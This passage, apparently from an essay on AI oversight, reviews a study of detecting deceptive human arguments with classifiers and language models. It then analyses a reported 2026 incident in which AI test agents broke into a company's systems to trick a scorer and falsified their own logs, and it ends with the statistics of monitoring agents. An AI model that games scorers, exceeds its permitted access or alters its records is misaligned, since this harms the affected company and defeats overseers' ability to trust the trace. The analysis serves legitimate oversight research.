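- For the first German set, participants argued for an assigned statement and afterwards reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not. The set has 1,031 texts, of which 62% are deceptive.
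- Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so a belief reported afterwards may not be the original one. For the second German set, participants first chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for it and one for its opposite, in random order. They also expected their texts to appear in a public forum, which was meant to raise the stakes. The set has 968 texts, half of them deceptive.
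- The English set followed the second procedure with participants in the UK. It has 804 texts, half of them deceptive.

The list paired each true statement with a false alternative, so a participant who believed the false one could write a sincere text that was false or a deceptive text that was true. One participant sincerely argued that camels store water in their humps. Another believed the same thing but, trying to deceive, wrote correctly that the humps are full of fat.

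Psychologists have proposed many verbal signs of lying, including shorter texts, less use of "I" and more negative emotion. Velutharambath and colleagues measured a wide range of these and found no statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three sets. In four older English collections, some signs correlated weakly with deception, though not always in the same direction. A word-based score for "authenticity" was higher in honest texts when people argued about issues such as abortion, but higher in deceptive texts when they described their plans for the coming week.

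Trained classifiers did no better. Velutharambath and colleagues trained four on the verbal signs and fine-tuned a small language model on the texts, then tested all five on statements not in the training data. Accuracy on the two balanced sets was between 46% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The same methods reached 71% to 78% on an older collection in which people argued for and against their own opinions. On the unbalanced German set, the fine-tuned model classified every test text as deceptive.

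### What prompting changed

Velutharambath and colleagues also gave the texts to four language models from 2024 without any training. The prompt explained that a writer might hold false beliefs, and that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. The table compares the English belief-based texts with the older opinion texts, using the larger part of each collection:

| Model | Belief-based: deceptive texts flagged | Belief-based: honest texts flagged | Opinions: deceptive texts flagged | Opinions: honest texts flagged |
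|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 19% | 59% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 6% | 23% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 13% | 10% | 1% |

All four models called most texts honest, the same truth bias that models showed with hotel reviews. But on the opinion texts, three models flagged mostly deceptive texts, so their flags were informative. On the belief-based texts, each model flagged deceptive and honest writers at nearly the same rate, as any overseer would if the two distributions were identical. The small differences in rate could all be due to chance.

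The second German set is a partial exception. GPT-4o-mini flagged 15% of the deceptive texts in that set and 7% of the honest ones, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The design may not have fully removed factual accuracy as a clue. If participants believed true statements more often than false ones, their deceptive texts would have defended false claims more often than their honest texts did, and a model that only flagged false claims would do slightly better than chance.

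The researchers then tried eight other prompts. Some listed things to look for, such as contradictions, and most included two honest and two deceptive examples. Half of them also told the model to reason step by step. On 150 English belief-based texts held back for testing, GPT-4o-mini gave these results:

| Prompt | Deceptive texts flagged | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9% | 16% |
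| Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 41% | 43% |
| Randomly chosen examples, with step-by-step reasoning | 51% | 44% |

On the belief-based texts, the longer prompts mostly lowered the model's threshold for calling a text deceptive, so it flagged many more honest texts as well as deceptive ones. Prompting helped far more on the opinion texts. When the examples were similar in meaning to the text under review, GPT-4o-mini caught 62% of deceptive texts instead of 3%, and wrongly flagged 11% of honest ones. A good prompt can therefore help a model use a difference that exists in the texts.

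Larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, did not perform substantially better. The study did not test any model trained to reason at length before answering, so its results do not rule out that a newer model could detect a difference.

Mistral 7B's explanations for its verdicts suggest why it failed. Despite the instruction about intention, it mostly discussed whether a text was accurate or plausible. When a participant claimed that camels' humps store water, knowing this was false, the model accepted the claim and described the writer as correcting a misconception.

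Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that the assignment hid the signs of lying. Honest and deceptive writers were both trying to persuade and could use the same techniques. Little was at stake, and nobody had to invent a story and keep it consistent under questioning. The researchers also acknowledge that their choice of verbal signs, or how they collected the texts, may explain why they found no correlations. Their result shows only that deception can be undetectable by these methods in one kind of writing.

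### From short texts to long records

The texts in the study had about four sentences on average, while an overseer may have thousands of an agent's messages. A long record helps if each message contains even a little evidence, but no record is long enough if the detector's true flag rates for deceptive and honest texts are equal. Suppose a detector flags 53% of deceptive texts and 47% of honest ones, which would look like guessing in a small test. By the formula above, about 640 independent texts from one writer would be enough to expose a consistent deceiver with a 1% false alarm rate.

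An overseer that can check the results of an agent's actions also has evidence that the belief study's classifiers could not have had. That study deliberately made factual accuracy a poor guide to intent, whereas the trivia saboteur had to give wrong answers to do any damage. A long record lets the overseer compare what an agent reported with what it did. In Anthropic's audit, the log exposed the saboteur that claimed to have fixed a safety monitor, although its report might have seemed honest by itself.

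The writers were also human, and they wrote against their own beliefs because a researcher asked them to. Results from the detectors that Goyal, Cen and Ho trained suggest that language models' lies may be easier to recognise, at least under some conditions.

The belief study therefore applies most directly to the parts of a trace where an agent argues for a decision or explains itself. An overseer should not expect an insincere explanation to sound different from a sincere one. The study is much weaker evidence about whether a long series of actions reveals a saboteur.

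### Inferring motive from a log

Even a detailed log of an agent's actions can leave its motive unclear. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the tasks' automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it, and that stealing the answers seemed less important to them.

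Besides a log of actions, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The messages would count as part of a behavioural trace, but the reasoning would not.

The actions alone fit several motives. An agent that takes private data from a company might be looking for answers, studying a scorer or stealing for someone else. Many of the agents' messages discuss ways to deceive the scorer, which narrows the possible motives considerably. However, Wijk and colleagues used the messages together with the agents' private reasoning and did not test whether the messages alone would have supported the same conclusion. We therefore can't tell from this incident whether an overseer without access to that reasoning would have identified the motive.

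This case shows how much an inference about motive can depend on what an agent believes. An agent had to submit a secret code to prove that it had completed a task. The agents had already found a way to calculate these codes, and Wijk and colleagues understand that submitting them would have earned full marks. But the agents had read a paper about the test and thought the scorer would also examine their transcripts and reject any code obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had set up no such check.

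An observer who knew how the scorer really worked, but saw only the agents' actions, would have had good reason to misjudge their goal. The agents kept breaking into systems even though they had the winning codes, so passing the test would have seemed an unlikely goal. Their actions make sense only given their mistaken belief about the scorer, which appears in their messages and reasoning. This is a practical example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which the same behaviour fits different goals.

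At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. Private reasoning was especially important for explaining why agents did this. An agent that falsifies a log might be hiding from a human investigator or from an automatic scorer, and the act can look the same in both cases. Whenever investigators saw an agent's reasoning and it explained the tampering, the target was the scorer.

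The reasoning also shows that agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined in anyway, partly to help other agents. An innocent mistake is therefore unlikely, but this doesn't establish adversarial intent, if that means aiming to cause harm. The agents knowingly harmed a company while pursuing a different goal. An overseer limited to the labels "hostile" and "honest" could not have classified them accurately.

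### How reliable the record is

Everything so far assumes that the trace records what happened. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents made the log show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out having missed subtler ones. An agent that can rewrite its own trace can make hostile records look more like honest ones without changing what it does, so an overseer needs a record that the agent cannot alter.

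Private reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because an agent that expects someone to read it could make it misleading. These agents seemed uninterested in manipulating their reasoning, even though they thought the scorer would read their transcripts. That makes their reasoning more credible here, but an agent that knows its overseer reads its reasoning may behave differently.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that its analysis often reflected the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators therefore warn that their account may be too charitable to the agents. Readers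 cannot easily check this, because OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning.

Some questions about motive cannot be answered from any record of past behaviour. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The first question requires new experiments on the agent and the second requires access to its training, both of which were outside the scope of this investigation.

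### What transfer to a new task would require

An overseer that works on one task has learned, in effect, how much more likely certain behaviour is from a hostile agent than from an honest one. It will work on a new task only if the same behaviour is visible there and means roughly the same thing. If it relies on wrong answers, someone must be able to tell which answers are wrong on the new task. Wording is also an unreliable guide across tasks, because the "authenticity" score shows that a sign of honesty in one kind of text can be a sign of deception in another.

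The overseer also needs to know how often honest agents err on the new task, and subtler sabotage requires a more precise estimate. In the test that distinguishes a 30% error rate from an honest rate of 25%, each wrong answer adds about 0.182 to an agent's running total and each right answer subtracts about 0.069. If honest agents on the new task err more than about 27.5% of the time, their total tends to rise, and the overseer will eventually accuse them. The test for a saboteur that errs 69% of the time works with a much less precise estimate, because the total for honest agents tends to rise only if they err more than about 47% of the time.

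Catching the subtler saboteur would therefore require knowing the honest error rate to within about two percentage points. Measuring it that precisely, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 independent rounds by agents known to be honest. Those agents would have to be as skilled as the suspected one and answer equally difficult questions. An organisation would have to repeat the measurement for every new type of work, and probably whenever it replaced its agents with a newer model.

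Musaffar and colleagues trained and tested their overseers on the same game and left other settings to future work. The belief study tested its classifiers on new statements, but the writers were still producing short persuasive arguments.

Other studies have trained detectors on one kind of material and tested them on another, mostly with discouraging results. Velutharambath and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods for detecting deceptive texts often generalised poorly to other domains. They also cite a cross-cultural comparison in which detectors did better on writers from the culture they were trained on. Goyal, Cen and Ho's detectors and Laubrock's fine-tuned model, both described earlier, also did much worse on new kinds of text.

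These studies classified texts, and none involved an overseer that follows an agent's actions over many rounds. The Werewolf-trained players that later played Chameleon come closer, because they had to judge other players in a game that was new to them. But we can learn little from the single game described earlier about how often they would accuse the wrong player.

A direct test would train an overseer on trivia and then have it monitor different work, such as software maintenance, without any labelled examples from the new task. The researchers would have to set the threshold for an accusation in advance, since choosing it afterwards would use knowledge of the new task. They would also need to test a copy of the same model without the trivia training, to see whether that training helped. Some of the honest agents should be bad at the work, as they should be in a better trivia experiment.
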